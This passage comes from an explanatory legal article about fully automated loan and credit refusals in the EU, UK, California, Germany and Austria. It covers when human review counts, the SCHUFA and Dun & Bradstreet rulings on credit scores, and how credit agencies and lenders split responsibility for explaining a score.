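Suppose instead that a lender refuses everyone whose credit report shows a bankruptcy in the past six years. The software looks for an entry and applies the rule, and it would be a stretch to call that an evaluation. On a broad reading of the draft, the committee made the decision, not the software. Someone refused under the rule would then have no right to human intervention under the UK provisions, even though no human had looked at their case. That would be a bad result for an applicant whose report lists the bankruptcy of another person with the same name, a mistake a reviewer could spot in minutes.

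A broad reading also conflicts with other guidance. People set speed limits in advance, yet the EU authorities treated an automatic speeding fine as an automated decision. The ICO itself once discussed written "if-then" rules for product eligibility as a simple kind of solely automated system. It observed that a human reviewer could easily find and fix a mistake if the customer challenged the decision, which assumes that the customer could challenge it. Uber's fraud software used dozens of rules too, yet the Amsterdam court found that Uber had profiled three of the drivers.

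A narrower reading would limit the exception to rules that don't sort people by facts about them. The exception would then cover refusing a type of payment card but not refusing people with a past bankruptcy. This reading also separates responsibility for a refusal from whether a human considered the applicant. A committee may be responsible for every refusal its rule produces, even though none of its members considered any of the people refused. If a lender could avoid the safeguards by accepting that responsibility, applicants would lose the chance of a human review because the committee's rule left no room for judgment.

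The ICO may still clarify the exception. Its consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and its *Technology* page lists the final guidance for winter 2026. In mid-November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising, still described the ICO's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

### California's three-part definition

Rules from California's privacy regulator apply to technology that uses computation "to replace or substantially replace human decisionmaking", according to the law firm Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. The National Law Review reports that human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision. That person must also review and analyse the output, along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make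 or change the decision based on their analysis.

A person has to meet all three conditions. A junior employee might understand a score and read the whole file, but if only a manager can reverse the refusal, the employee's review doesn't count. According to another National Law Review article, fairly senior staff will therefore probably do much of the reviewing.

The regulator, the CPPA, originally planned to cover more decisions. A November 2024 draft, quoted in SHRM's *What Is ADMT?*, included technology used to "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". An earlier CPPA fact sheet described technology that a person relies on to make a decision. Under rules like those, a scoring model could be covered even when a competent loan officer had the final say. Under the final version, a company can take a decision outside the rules by giving it to a qualified reviewer.

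The regulator finalised the rules in July 2025, and companies' duties on automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027. The rules cover lending, but California's privacy law exempts much of the personal data that banks handle under federal financial privacy law, so the rules may apply to fewer loan refusals than the definition suggests.

California will have a separate law for workers from 1 July 2027. Under GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the text of an act signed on 30 September 2026, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it primarily, a human must corroborate the decision using relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or the data behind the output. An employer that can't corroborate the output may not use it for the decision. The reviewer therefore needs more than the authority to disagree. The law gives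 consumers no similar protection.

### One committee under each definition

Suppose a lender's credit committee meets every quarter, studies recent defaults and sets a new cut-off. Software scores each application and refuses every applicant who doesn't meet the cut-off, without anyone seeing the individual files. The table compares those refusals with refusals under the lender's flat rule, which excludes anyone with a past bankruptcy.

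| Definition | Refusal for a score on the wrong side of the cut-off | Refusal under the bankruptcy rule |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated | Probably solely automated |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Solely automated | Probably solely automated |
| ICO draft guidance | Solely automated | Unclear, because the payment-card exception might apply |
| California's rules | No human involvement | No human involvement |

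Every definition leads to the same answer in the first column, for much the same reason. The committee comes closest to being involved under California's rules, because its members may know how to interpret a score and have the authority to change the cut-off. But they never review the output for the person the software refuses.

Meeting more often wouldn't change this, and neither would reading a sample of refused applications at each meeting. A committee that met every Monday would have better information about defaults and could correct a bad cut-off sooner. Baum and Laux would count that as anticipatory involvement in the process, but they agree that it isn't involvement in the individual decision. Reading the sample might improve the next cut-off, but those applicants would already have been refused, and nobody would have looked at the other applications.

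A referral band would make a difference only for the applicants inside it. If a loan officer properly reviews every application that scores between 0.65 and 0.80, those applicants get a human decision, while someone at 0.64 gets an automated one. Applicants at 0.64 and 0.66 might receive the same letter, but the first could have a legal right to ask for a human and the second might not, because a human has already taken part in that decision.

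A person can also decide a case before the software processes it. The credit rule in the *Process Harness* paper contained a line rejecting applicant 4321 because of a regulatory restriction. If an employee looked into the applicant's circumstances and then wrote the line, the employee made the decision and the software only carried it out. If the line came from an automatic feed of restricted customers that nobody checked, the refusal was as automated as the one on Sunday night.

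## When fully automated decisions are allowed, and what the consumer can demand

The Sunday refusal was solely automated, but it could still be lawful. A lender that relies on one of the three exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR can keep using its software as long as it offers refused applicants certain safeguards.

### Exceptions and safeguards

A company may make a significant decision about a person without human involvement if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with them, if EU or national law authorises it, or if they have explicitly consented.

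A law that authorises automated decisions must itself protect the people affected. The GDPR's preamble gives monitoring fraud and tax evasion as an example of what such a law may authorise, but few ordinary loan refusals would qualify.

Consent has to be freely given, and applicants have little real choice if they can't apply for a loan without ticking a box that accepts an automated decision. Consent is more convincing if the lender offers the same loan through a loan officer and the applicant chooses the automated decision to get an answer sooner. Insurers that use sensitive data, such as health records, can't rely on the contract exception alone. They need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

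A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The employee who intervenes must be able to reopen the file, because listening to the person isn't enough. The company must normally respond to a request within a month, but can take two more months if the request is complex. It usually can't charge a fee.

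If the Sunday applicant had used these rights, a reviewer might have noticed the missing credit limit, obtained the figure and approved the loan. But the lender could lawfully have taken the full month to respond, and by then the applicant could have lost the flat. An applicant whose file was accurate has the right to have someone review the decision, but not to a different answer.

### When automation is "necessary" for a contract

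A lender has to decide whether to lend before it can make a contract, but people disagree about whether it has to make that decision automatically.

In their 2017 guidelines, the EU data protection authorities took the fairly strict view that a company must show automation is necessary, taking into account whether it could use a method that intrudes less on privacy. Their example is an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and can't practically produce a shortlist without software.

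The invented lender with 10,000 applicants would struggle to meet that standard, because reading every file would cost €200,000 and it makes €1.2 million from the loans it approves. Its best argument is that human review isn't an equally effective alternative, since a person couldn't have answered on Sunday night. How good that argument is depends on what "effective" means. If it includes speed and cost, software will nearly always be more effective. If it means approving the right people, the lender needs evidence comparing its reviewers' decisions with its model's.

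The privacy comparison is odd too, because a loan officer who reads someone's bank statements arguably intrudes more than software that adds them up. A refused applicant is more likely to complain that nobody considered the case than that too many people saw the data, and a test based on intrusion doesn't measure whether anyone considered the case.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission tried to settle the question in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Article 22 would list the cases in which companies may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The contract exception would apply even if a person could have made the decision.

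The first change is smaller than it looks, because "you may do this only in three cases" and "you may not do this except in three cases" permit the same things. But courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might read a list of permissions more generously.

That was the main worry of the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026*, adopted on 10 February 2026, they pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice had already interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. They wanted the new text to state the prohibition explicitly, and asked for confirmation that individuals would keep a right they could invoke themselves.

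The EDPB and EDPS agreed with part of the Commission's aim on necessity. They accepted that automation shouldn't be ruled out just because a human could theoretically make the decision. But they thought the new wording was hard to reconcile with the word "necessary" and might suggest that companies could automate any decision connected with a contract. They recommended moving the clarification to a recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. The recital should also state, they said, that automation is necessary only if the company has no equally effective and less intrusive means, "automated or not".

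Those last three words matter a great deal to lenders. Under the Commission's recital, companies were to choose the less intrusive option when several equally effective *automated* solutions exist, so a lender would have to compare two scoring models with each other but not with a loan officer.

Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, mostly sided with the regulators. An early Council draft appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council's presidency then brought back a milder version of the changes. Its explanatory note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a text that keeps the prohibition, the individual right and the three existing exceptions, and clarifies necessity only in the recital.

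The presidency's draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), has the same structure. According to its recital, a decision can be necessary for a contract even if software isn't the only way to make it. The recital also appears to keep the Commission's comparison between automated solutions, without the regulators' "or not". So the governments kept the prohibition but gave lenders a better argument that an exception applies to them.

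Critics of the GDPR dislike this approach for other reasons. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on a law and economics blog, criticizes the Council for cutting back the legislation, adding to the recitals and leaving more for regulators to interpret. That reasonably describes what happened to Article 22. A recital guides judges but doesn't bind them as an article does, and a court could still decide that a lender with plenty of staff didn't need to automate.

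The Council expected to agree its position in June, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by AAVIT, a Czech IT association. The Council announced an agreement on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes changes concerning personal data, AI training and cookies, but none to automated decisions. The Council will therefore probably defend something close to the May wording, although governments could have altered it since.

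The European Parliament has not yet settled its own position, which Rudl reports is due in February. A draft that two of its committees negotiated in June "largely preserves" the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since proposed over 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, which the privacy group noyb analysed for its *Ranking*. Once Parliament has settled its position, it must negotiate a common text with the Council. The existing Article 22 applies until they adopt one.

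### Permission in Britain, a choice in California

Since the reform of February 2026, British lenders in most cases no longer need to show that a fully automated decision is necessary. A company can rely on any ordinary legal ground for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. The old restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. In return, the company must tell people about the decisions, let them make representations, have a person intervene if they ask, and let them contest the result.

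A refused applicant in London therefore has much the same safeguards as one in Paris. But the Paris applicant can argue that the lender should never have automated the decision, and a regulator there can order the lender to stop even if it offered every applicant a review. In London, the argument will usually be about whether the lender provided the safeguards properly. The UK approach may leave applicants little worse off if companies take reviews seriously, but if they don't, a British regulator has fewer legal grounds to act.

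From January 2027, California's rules require a company that uses covered technology for a significant decision to notify consumers beforehand and generally let them opt out. The company can withhold the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a qualified human reviewer, who must consider what the consumer submits and be able to overturn the decision.

Most lenders would probably choose to offer an appeal rather than an opt-out, because only people who are unhappy with the result have a reason to appeal. People can opt out before they know the result, so the lender would also have to pay for human decisions on some applicants the machine would have accepted. The rules won't help Californians who are refused insurance, because the regulator dropped insurance from its final list of covered decisions.

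### Extra rights for borrowers

All these rights apply only when a human did little before the decision. An applicant refused by a competent loan officer usually can't use them, even if the officer relied heavily on a score. An EU law on consumer credit, Directive 2023/2225, removes that obstacle for many borrowers.

Under the directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, a borrower can request human intervention whenever the lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if the assessment is only partly automated. The borrower can ask for an explanation, give their own view, and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant if it used automated processing, and explain how to get a human assessment and contest the result.

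Applicants just inside and just outside a lender's referral band can therefore both ask for a review, which Article 22 doesn't guarantee. The lender also has less reason to have someone sign refusals as a formality, since the applicant would still have the right to a review.

The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages, so it would cover the Sunday applicant's 60,000. It doesn't entitle anyone to credit, and it allows lenders to lend only if their assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. The directive doesn't define "likely" as a percentage, but an applicant with an 88% chance of repaying would seem to qualify. If so, the lender's own cut-off, not the law, prevents a reviewer from approving that person.

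Under a separate directive, 2023/2673, people who buy financial services at a distance have had a right since 19 June 2026 to reach a human when the seller uses online tools such as a chatbot. They can use this right before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The human must use the same language as the information the seller provided. Where another EU law has its own rules about explaining a particular product, those rules apply instead.

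This right concerns explanations of the product, so a customer can't use it to reopen a refused application. But it would help a customer who suspects that a chatbot has misdescribed an insurance policy, because asking the chatbot again is a poor way to check.

### What a human decision is worth

Legislators seem confident that people benefit from having a human look at their case. Reuben Binns (2020), a computer scientist who studies data protection, offers one of the better reasons in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*. He starts from the idea of individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits without generalising from other cases. A statistical model can't do this, because it works by generalising from other cases. An applicant's 12% risk of default, for example, is an estimate based on what happened to other people with similar files. Binns concludes that individual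 justice requires human judgment.

Loan officers generalise too. An officer who trusts an applicant because she has had the same job for eleven years is relying on how people in steady jobs usually behave. Officers may also be inconsistent and give different answers to two people with identical files. Binns accepts that individual justice can conflict with other things we want from a fair procedure, such as consistency.

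Still, even if both generalise, a person can consider relevant facts that a fixed model wasn't built to take in. Suppose the applicant's income fell last year because she was caring for her father, who has since died, and she has returned to her old job. The model has no field for this. A loan officer can recognise that it matters without having seen a similar case, and can ask for a letter from her employer. A right to human review is therefore more useful when the applicant knows something relevant that isn't in the file.

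The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) is more sceptical. *A Right to a Human Decision* is about decisions by the state, such as bail and welfare, but much of the argument also applies to banks. Huq considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and rejects them all. Accuracy doesn't justify such a right, because machines are sometimes more accurate than people. People's interest in taking part and hearing reasons doesn't justify it either, since human officials often offer neither, and a company can design an automated procedure to accept evidence and give explanations. The complaint that machines don't treat people as individuals is open to the objection about loan officers. Huq also finds that possible harmful side effects on other people don't justify a general right.

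Huq would usually prefer a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision*. In statistics, a model is calibrated if its estimates match what happens, so that about 12 in every 100 people it gives a 12% risk of default do default. Huq's proposed right is broader and would also let people challenge a system over due process, privacy or discrimination. Its advantage is that a court could order a company to fix the system for everyone, including people who never complained.

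Calibration alone would not be enough. In the invented example of 10,000 applicants, the model is perfectly calibrated and the lender still refuses 1,580 good payers. A model that gave every applicant the average risk of 8.2% would also be calibrated, because its estimates would match the overall result, but it would be useless for separating safe borrowers from risky ones.

A calibrated model can also be badly wrong about a smaller group. Suppose a model assigns a 12% risk to each of 1,000 people, and 120 of them would default. Another bank has failed to report a credit limit for 100 of these people, and only six of those 100 would default. Among the other 900, 114 would default.

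| Applicants scored at 12% | Number | Would default | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit limit missing | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| File complete | 900 | 114 | 12.7% |
| All | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |

With its 10% cut-off, the lender is refusing 100 people whose true risk is 6%. An auditor who checked only the bottom row would miss this. The auditor could find these people by checking incomplete files separately, but would first have to suspect that incomplete files were a problem.

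Human review is one way to raise that suspicion. If one of the 100 asks for a review and the reviewer spots the missing limit, the lender can correct that file and then look for the other 99. If it corrects only that file, the review has helped one applicant and left the fault in place. Huq's proposal therefore seems better for faults that someone has already identified, and Binns's human reviewer for facts and faults that nobody anticipated when building the model. Neither offers much to an applicant at 12% whose file is accurate and complete. A reviewer with no further information can only apply a different cut-off.

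### Reviewing first or waiting to be asked

Most of these laws give people a review only if they request one, whereas a lender with a referral band reviews files before refusing anyone. The results can be very different even with the same reviewers.

Among the invented lender's 1,000 applicants with a 12% risk of default, 616 good payers get loans if a reviewer reads every file first. If the software instead refuses them all and one in ten asks for a review, about 62 good payers get loans, assuming they are no more likely to ask than anyone else. The other 554 would have been approved if they had asked. Good payers may have more reason to ask, but even if three in ten of them did, only about 185 would get loans.

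Few people may ask, because an applicant has to understand the letter, collect documents and wait. Suppose this takes an evening that the applicant values at €50, and the loan would be worth €300 more to them than the next best option. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance of success is better than one in six. A good payer's chance in the example is 70%, but the refusal letter doesn't include this figure, and someone who guesses one in ten won't ask. The lender could encourage requests at almost no cost by printing the success rate in the letter.

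The lender may not want to review every refusal. Reviewing applicants with a 12% risk of default earns this lender about €35 a file, so it has good reason to review them all without being asked. Reviewing applicants with a 30% risk loses it €197 a file on average, mostly because the reviewer approves some people who default. The law gives both groups the right to ask for a review. To limit its losses, a lender can make the request form hard to find, or tell reviewers to refuse again quickly, which reduces the cost of a review to €20.

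Applicants may also need a copy of their own data before they can tell what to challenge. The Commission's proposal would have let companies refuse or charge for access requests from people who abuse their rights for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might have accused someone preparing to dispute a refusal of such abuse. The EDPB and EDPS objected that the Court of Justice allows people to request their data for other reasons. The Council of the EU's May draft instead requires the company to demonstrate that the person had an abusive intention, for example because they offered to withdraw the request in return for some benefit.

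Reviewing files first makes everyone in the referral band wait until Monday, including people the software would have accepted on Sunday, and the lender may recover the reviewers' wages through higher interest rates. Reviewing every application would be wasteful, since most are straightforward. A lender could instead refer any refusal based on an incomplete file, without waiting for the applicant to ask. The Sunday applicant had no way of knowing that another bank had left a field empty, but the lender's software can easily detect it.

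## Who is responsible when one company scores and another decides

The Sunday lender ran the scoring model itself. In Germany and Austria, banks, phone companies and energy suppliers often buy scores from credit agencies, which collect records about people and calculate how likely they are to pay. If a bought score leads to a refusal, the agency can say it refused nobody, and the lender can say it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

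### The refused loan in the SCHUFA case

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, scores people by predicting that each person will behave as others with similar characteristics did. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) examined this practice in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

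OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The CJEU answered that a score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so the effect on OQ was serious enough to count.

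Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, reports that a bank employee made the final decision to refuse OQ. According to Noguera, companies had understood that a human at the last step kept the process outside Article 22. Since the ruling, an employee who nearly always follows the score doesn't keep the agency's scoring outside the article. An employee does so only if other evidence regularly changes the outcome, because then the score no longer determines the result.

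### The gap between the two companies

SCHUFA argued that its score was only preparation and that only the lender's refusal could be a decision. The CJEU thought this would leave "a lacuna in legal protection". The agency knows how it calculated the score, but the rules on automated decisions would not require it to explain. The lender might have to explain, but it generally doesn't have the information.

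The Court was also worried that companies could get around Article 22. Suppose a lender moves its scoring department into a separate company and buys scores from it. The applicant gets the same score from the same data, and the same refusal. If only the final step counted as the decision, the applicant would lose the right to an explanation of the score because the lender had restructured.

This is a good reason to make agencies explain their scores. But Article 22 also prohibits automated decisions unless an exception applies, and it is less obvious that the prohibition should extend to agencies.

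### How much reliance is enough

The strongest objection to the ruling is that a score becomes a yes or a no only when someone sets a cut-off. Suppose the Sunday applicant's 0.70 had come from an agency. The lender would have refused a loan of 60,000 and approved one of 50,000, and a lender with a cut-off of 0.65 would have approved both, even though the agency did the same thing in each case.

The CJEU said the score has to play a "determining role", but it gave no percentage. A refusal rate can also mislead. If a lender refuses 970 of the 1,000 applicants below its cut-off, it may have relied strongly on the score, or it might have refused most of them anyway because their bank statements showed missed payments. The lender could find out by running the 970 files again with a passing score and everything else unchanged. If it now accepts 900, the score decided those cases, but if it accepts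 only 50, something else decided most of the refusals.

An agency can't run this test, because it doesn't have the rest of the file and often won't know who was refused. It can ask its customers how they use its scores, but a customer who wants to keep buying them has a reason to play down how much they matter. Sometimes the agency can infer this from the circumstances. If its database is connected to a sign-up form that sends refusals within a minute, the agency should suspect that nobody is weighing other evidence.

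Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited agencies' duty to explain scores. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in April 2019. A lower court held that the agency owed him an explanation, because companies could use such a score to refuse payment by invoice or in instalments. The agency appealed, asking whether it was enough that the score might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that it wasn't. There has to be a concrete decision about the person, based to a significant degree on the score, and the lower court hadn't established one.

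That seems a fair reading of the SCHUFA ruling, since a score that nobody relied on hasn't affected anyone. But it makes the right to an explanation harder to use, because applicants must first find out how the lender used the score, and the lender may be the only one who knows. People who want to understand their score before they apply for anything can still ask the agency for their data, but they can't demand an explanation under the rules on automated decisions.

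### One refusal, lawful and unlawful

In October 2023 an Austrian man tried to switch to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft through a switching service. He received an email welcoming him as a customer and, within the same minute, another refusing him because of his credit standing. The supplier had automatically requested his score from the credit agency KSV1870, whose scores rise with risk. By his account, the score was 403. The supplier apparently refused everyone at 400 or above.

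Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), had to divide responsibility between the two companies. KSV1870 argued that it had no say in whether a supplier accepted a customer, and called its score a "simple recommendation". The authority applied the SCHUFA ruling and found that the agency had made an automated decision. The agency had broken the law because none of the exceptions in Article 22 applied. The man hadn't consented, no law authorised the decision, and KSV1870 had no contract with him and had never meant to make one. The authority prohibited the agency from scoring him for use in automated decisions unless he consents.

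The supplier had also made an automated decision, but the authority found it lawful because automation was necessary for a contract. The supplier received 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month. Checking 6,000 by hand at half an hour each would have taken 3,000 hours a month, the work of about 18 full-time employees, which the authority considered unreasonable. The supplier had also offered the man a different tariff after he objected, but by then he had signed a contract with a competitor that was more expensive than the one he had first applied for.

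The calculation assumes that staff would check every application. If the supplier had reviewed only applicants just past the cut-off, and they made up 2% of the 6,000, the reviews would have taken 60 hours a month. A man three points over the limit would have been an obvious person to review.

Oddly, the supplier is allowed to refuse people automatically based on a score that the agency can't lawfully give it without their consent. In practice, the consent requirement is therefore a problem for the supplier too. The likely solution is another consent box on the sign-up form, which an applicant who needs electricity isn't very free to leave empty.

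The critics of the SCHUFA ruling have their best case on the contract exception. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract between the person and "a data controller", but the Austrian authority considered only whether the person had a contract with the agency. Under that approach, a lender that does its own scoring can use the exception, but an agency that calculates an identical score for the lender can't. The CJEU wanted to stop companies from escaping their duties by splitting the work, yet the authority's approach can make lawful scoring unlawful just because the work is split. Lawmakers could fix this by letting an agency rely on the lender's exception as long as the agency explains the score and corrects mistakes.

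KSV1870 also pointed out that it had calculated the score before the CJEU ruled in December 2023. The authority replied that the Court's interpretation also applies to earlier events. So a company can be legally responsible for breaking a rule that it had some reason to think didn't apply to it, though that reason would matter more in deciding whether to blame the company.

### What the supplier still had to explain

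Neither company had given the man a proper explanation. In its refusal, the supplier referred him to KSV1870 for any questions. KSV1870 stated in its privacy notice that the business partner alone made the assessment.

The authority gave both companies four weeks to explain, in terms an average person could understand, which of his data had gone into the score, what statistical principles it was based on, and how each piece of data had affected the result. The supplier had to meet the same standard as the agency, although it hadn't calculated the score. A company that buys scores therefore can't transfer its duty to explain them to the seller. It has to get the explanation from the seller or stop making automated decisions with scores it can't explain.

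The agency, KSV1870, treated one of the man's letters as a request for correction, had someone check his score by hand, and lowered it in his favor. But correcting a score doesn't reopen an application that another company has already refused.

### Germany after the ruling

An existing German law allows companies to use a score when deciding on a contract if the data are demonstrably relevant, the statistical method is scientifically recognised, and the score isn't based only on addresses. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted whether this law could authorise SCHUFA's scoring, because it covers using a score but not calculating one. The CJEU added that any national law authorising automated decisions must provide safeguards, including human intervention and measures to reduce errors.

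In February 2024 the German government proposed a new provision on scoring, which would have banned the use of people's names, addresses and social media data. The parliamentary term ended before the Bundestag passed it.

German courts and regulators have concentrated on explanations. In *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth ordered a credit agency to give a woman information about her score. According to the published headnotes, an agency must explain which data affected the score, how, and with what weight, and can't refuse by citing trade secrets. A person may also be able to claim damages for feeling powerless because of automated processing they can neither understand nor control. That could matter to refused applicants who can't prove they lost money.

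datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* groups a Hamburg decision with the Austrian one as applications of the SCHUFA ruling to the credit and financial sectors. Hamburg's regulator also imposed the €492,000 fine over poorly explained card refusals.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading case on what an explanation must contain began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

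CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her, which the court found insufficient. When she tried to enforce the ruling, the City of Vienna decided that the agency had already done enough, although the agency had told her nothing more since the ruling.

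CK challenged that decision in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what information she needed. The expert's list included CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the agency's answers.

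She had good reason to want to check them. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her showed very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month.

The Vienna court referred the case to the CJEU, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" matters because a general account of how scoring works could describe the agency's method correctly without explaining her result. If the agency had produced two conflicting assessments, it had to explain the difference.

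The Court didn't adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because most people couldn't understand them. It suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. For example, an agency could tell someone that they would have passed with one missed payment on their record instead of two.

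A company also cannot withhold an explanation just by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. EU law overrides an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when doing so would protect a trade secret.

This is a sensible compromise, since an agency has a legitimate interest in keeping competitors from copying its model. But it depends on applicants being willing to go to court. The CJEU ruled 64 months after CK won her case in Austria, and the phone contract would have cost her €640 over that time.

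The CJEU interprets EU law but doesn't settle the dispute, so CK's case went back to Vienna. In May 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the ruling to a separate complaint from 2018. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the credit agency had denied making automated decisions or having any specific score for the complainant, but it emerged during the proceedings that the agency had given companies scores indicating "very good creditworthiness". The agency claimed trade secrecy but never submitted the secrets to the court, despite repeated requests. The court ordered it to explain its logic within four weeks.

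### Contesting a rule that nobody will state

In the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the CJEU links the right to an explanation with the right to contest a decision. To contest a refusal effectively, an applicant needs to know what data the companies used, how the data affected the score, and what score was required. When one company scores and another decides, neither may be able to explain all three.

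Suppose again that an agency calculated the Sunday applicant's score. The lender says the loan required 0.75 and the applicant had 0.70, but it doesn't know why the applicant scored 0.70. The agency says it considered repayment history and use of existing credit, but it doesn't know what score the lender required. Both statements are true, but the applicant still doesn't know what to challenge.

Suppose someone tells the applicant: "Your other bank didn't report your credit limit, so we treated your highest balance as the limit. With the real limit, your score would have been 0.78, which is enough for this loan." The applicant can send a bank statement showing the limit and ask for a new decision. The explanation contains no formula and reveals very little that a competitor could use.

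A list of the data used is less helpful. Magenta (2026), an Austrian mobile phone company, publicly describes the scores it gets from the credit agency CRIF. One of them uses age, sex, name and addresses as well as payment records. This is useful for customers to know, and some may object to it. But someone refused despite a clean payment record would also need to know whether a different address would have changed the result.

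Counterfactual explanations can mislead too, because there are usually several possible ones. The Sunday applicant would also have been approved for a loan of 50,000. If the lender mentions only that, its explanation is accurate, easy to understand and useful, but it hides the mistake. An applicant who accepts the smaller loan may never learn about the missing limit. A lender that wants people to be able to correct errors should therefore start its explanation with anything missing or estimated in the file.

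A counterfactual also can't show whether a rule is good. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post, describes work by three researchers in Germany who argue that the most popular technical methods for explaining a decision can't reveal whether it was wrong. An applicant who learns that they would have been approved with a 9% risk of default instead of 12% still doesn't know why the cut-off is 10%.

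### Agencies, lenders and software vendors

Lenders also buy software that they run on their own applicants' data. Unlike a credit agency, the software vendor may never see those data and usually has no records of its own about the applicants. The table shows each company's typical position under EU law, though contracts can change it.

| | Credit agency | Lender | Software vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
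| Controls the cut-off? | Usually not | Yes | Usually not, unless the lender keeps a default setting |
| Can correct the data? | Yes, in its own records | Yes, in the application and its own records | Usually not |
| Can explain the result? | Why the applicant got this score | Why this score led to a refusal | How the model works in general |
| Must explain it to the applicant? | Yes, if the lender relied strongly on the score | Yes, if the refusal was solely automated | Usually not directly |

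Control of the cut-off is less clear in practice than in the table. KSV1870 divides its scores into risk classes, and the energy supplier referred its refused customer to them. If an agency labels a class "high risk" and most of its clients refuse everyone in that class, the agency has more or less set their cut-off. A software vendor can have the same effect by suggesting a cut-off that the lender never reconsiders. The lender is still responsible for adopting the cut-off, but the company that suggested it should be able to explain where it came from.

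The table also leaves out the bank that failed to report the credit limit. An agency can change its own record, but it may need that bank to confirm the right figure. The mistake could return with the next monthly report if the bank doesn't correct its own records.

A vendor that only sells a model does not deal directly with the applicant. If a vendor runs the model for the lender and handles data only on the lender's instructions, the lender remains the controller. Data protection law holds the controller responsible for how and why the data are used. A vendor that chooses the data and uses them for its own purposes looks more like a credit agency, and the reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling could apply to its scores.

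Lenders now have another reason to settle this before buying scores. According to SmarterArticles, the explanation they owe borrowers under the consumer credit directive must cover the logic and risks of the processing and how it affected the decision. A lender doesn't necessarily need the seller's formula to give that explanation, but its contract should entitle it to the main reasons for each score, a warning when data are missing, and a quick recalculation when someone corrects the file. The lender could then answer the applicant itself instead of sending them to an unfamiliar scoring company.

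## What human reviewers change in practice

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had persistent bone pain. In the fall of 2021, a $350 blood test confirmed the vitamin D deficiency his own doctor suspected. Cigna, a large US insurer that managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". One of Cigna's medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims, had signed the denial letter. Officially, a qualified person made this decision, whereas nobody at the lender had seen the Sunday application.

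### Refusals signed in batches

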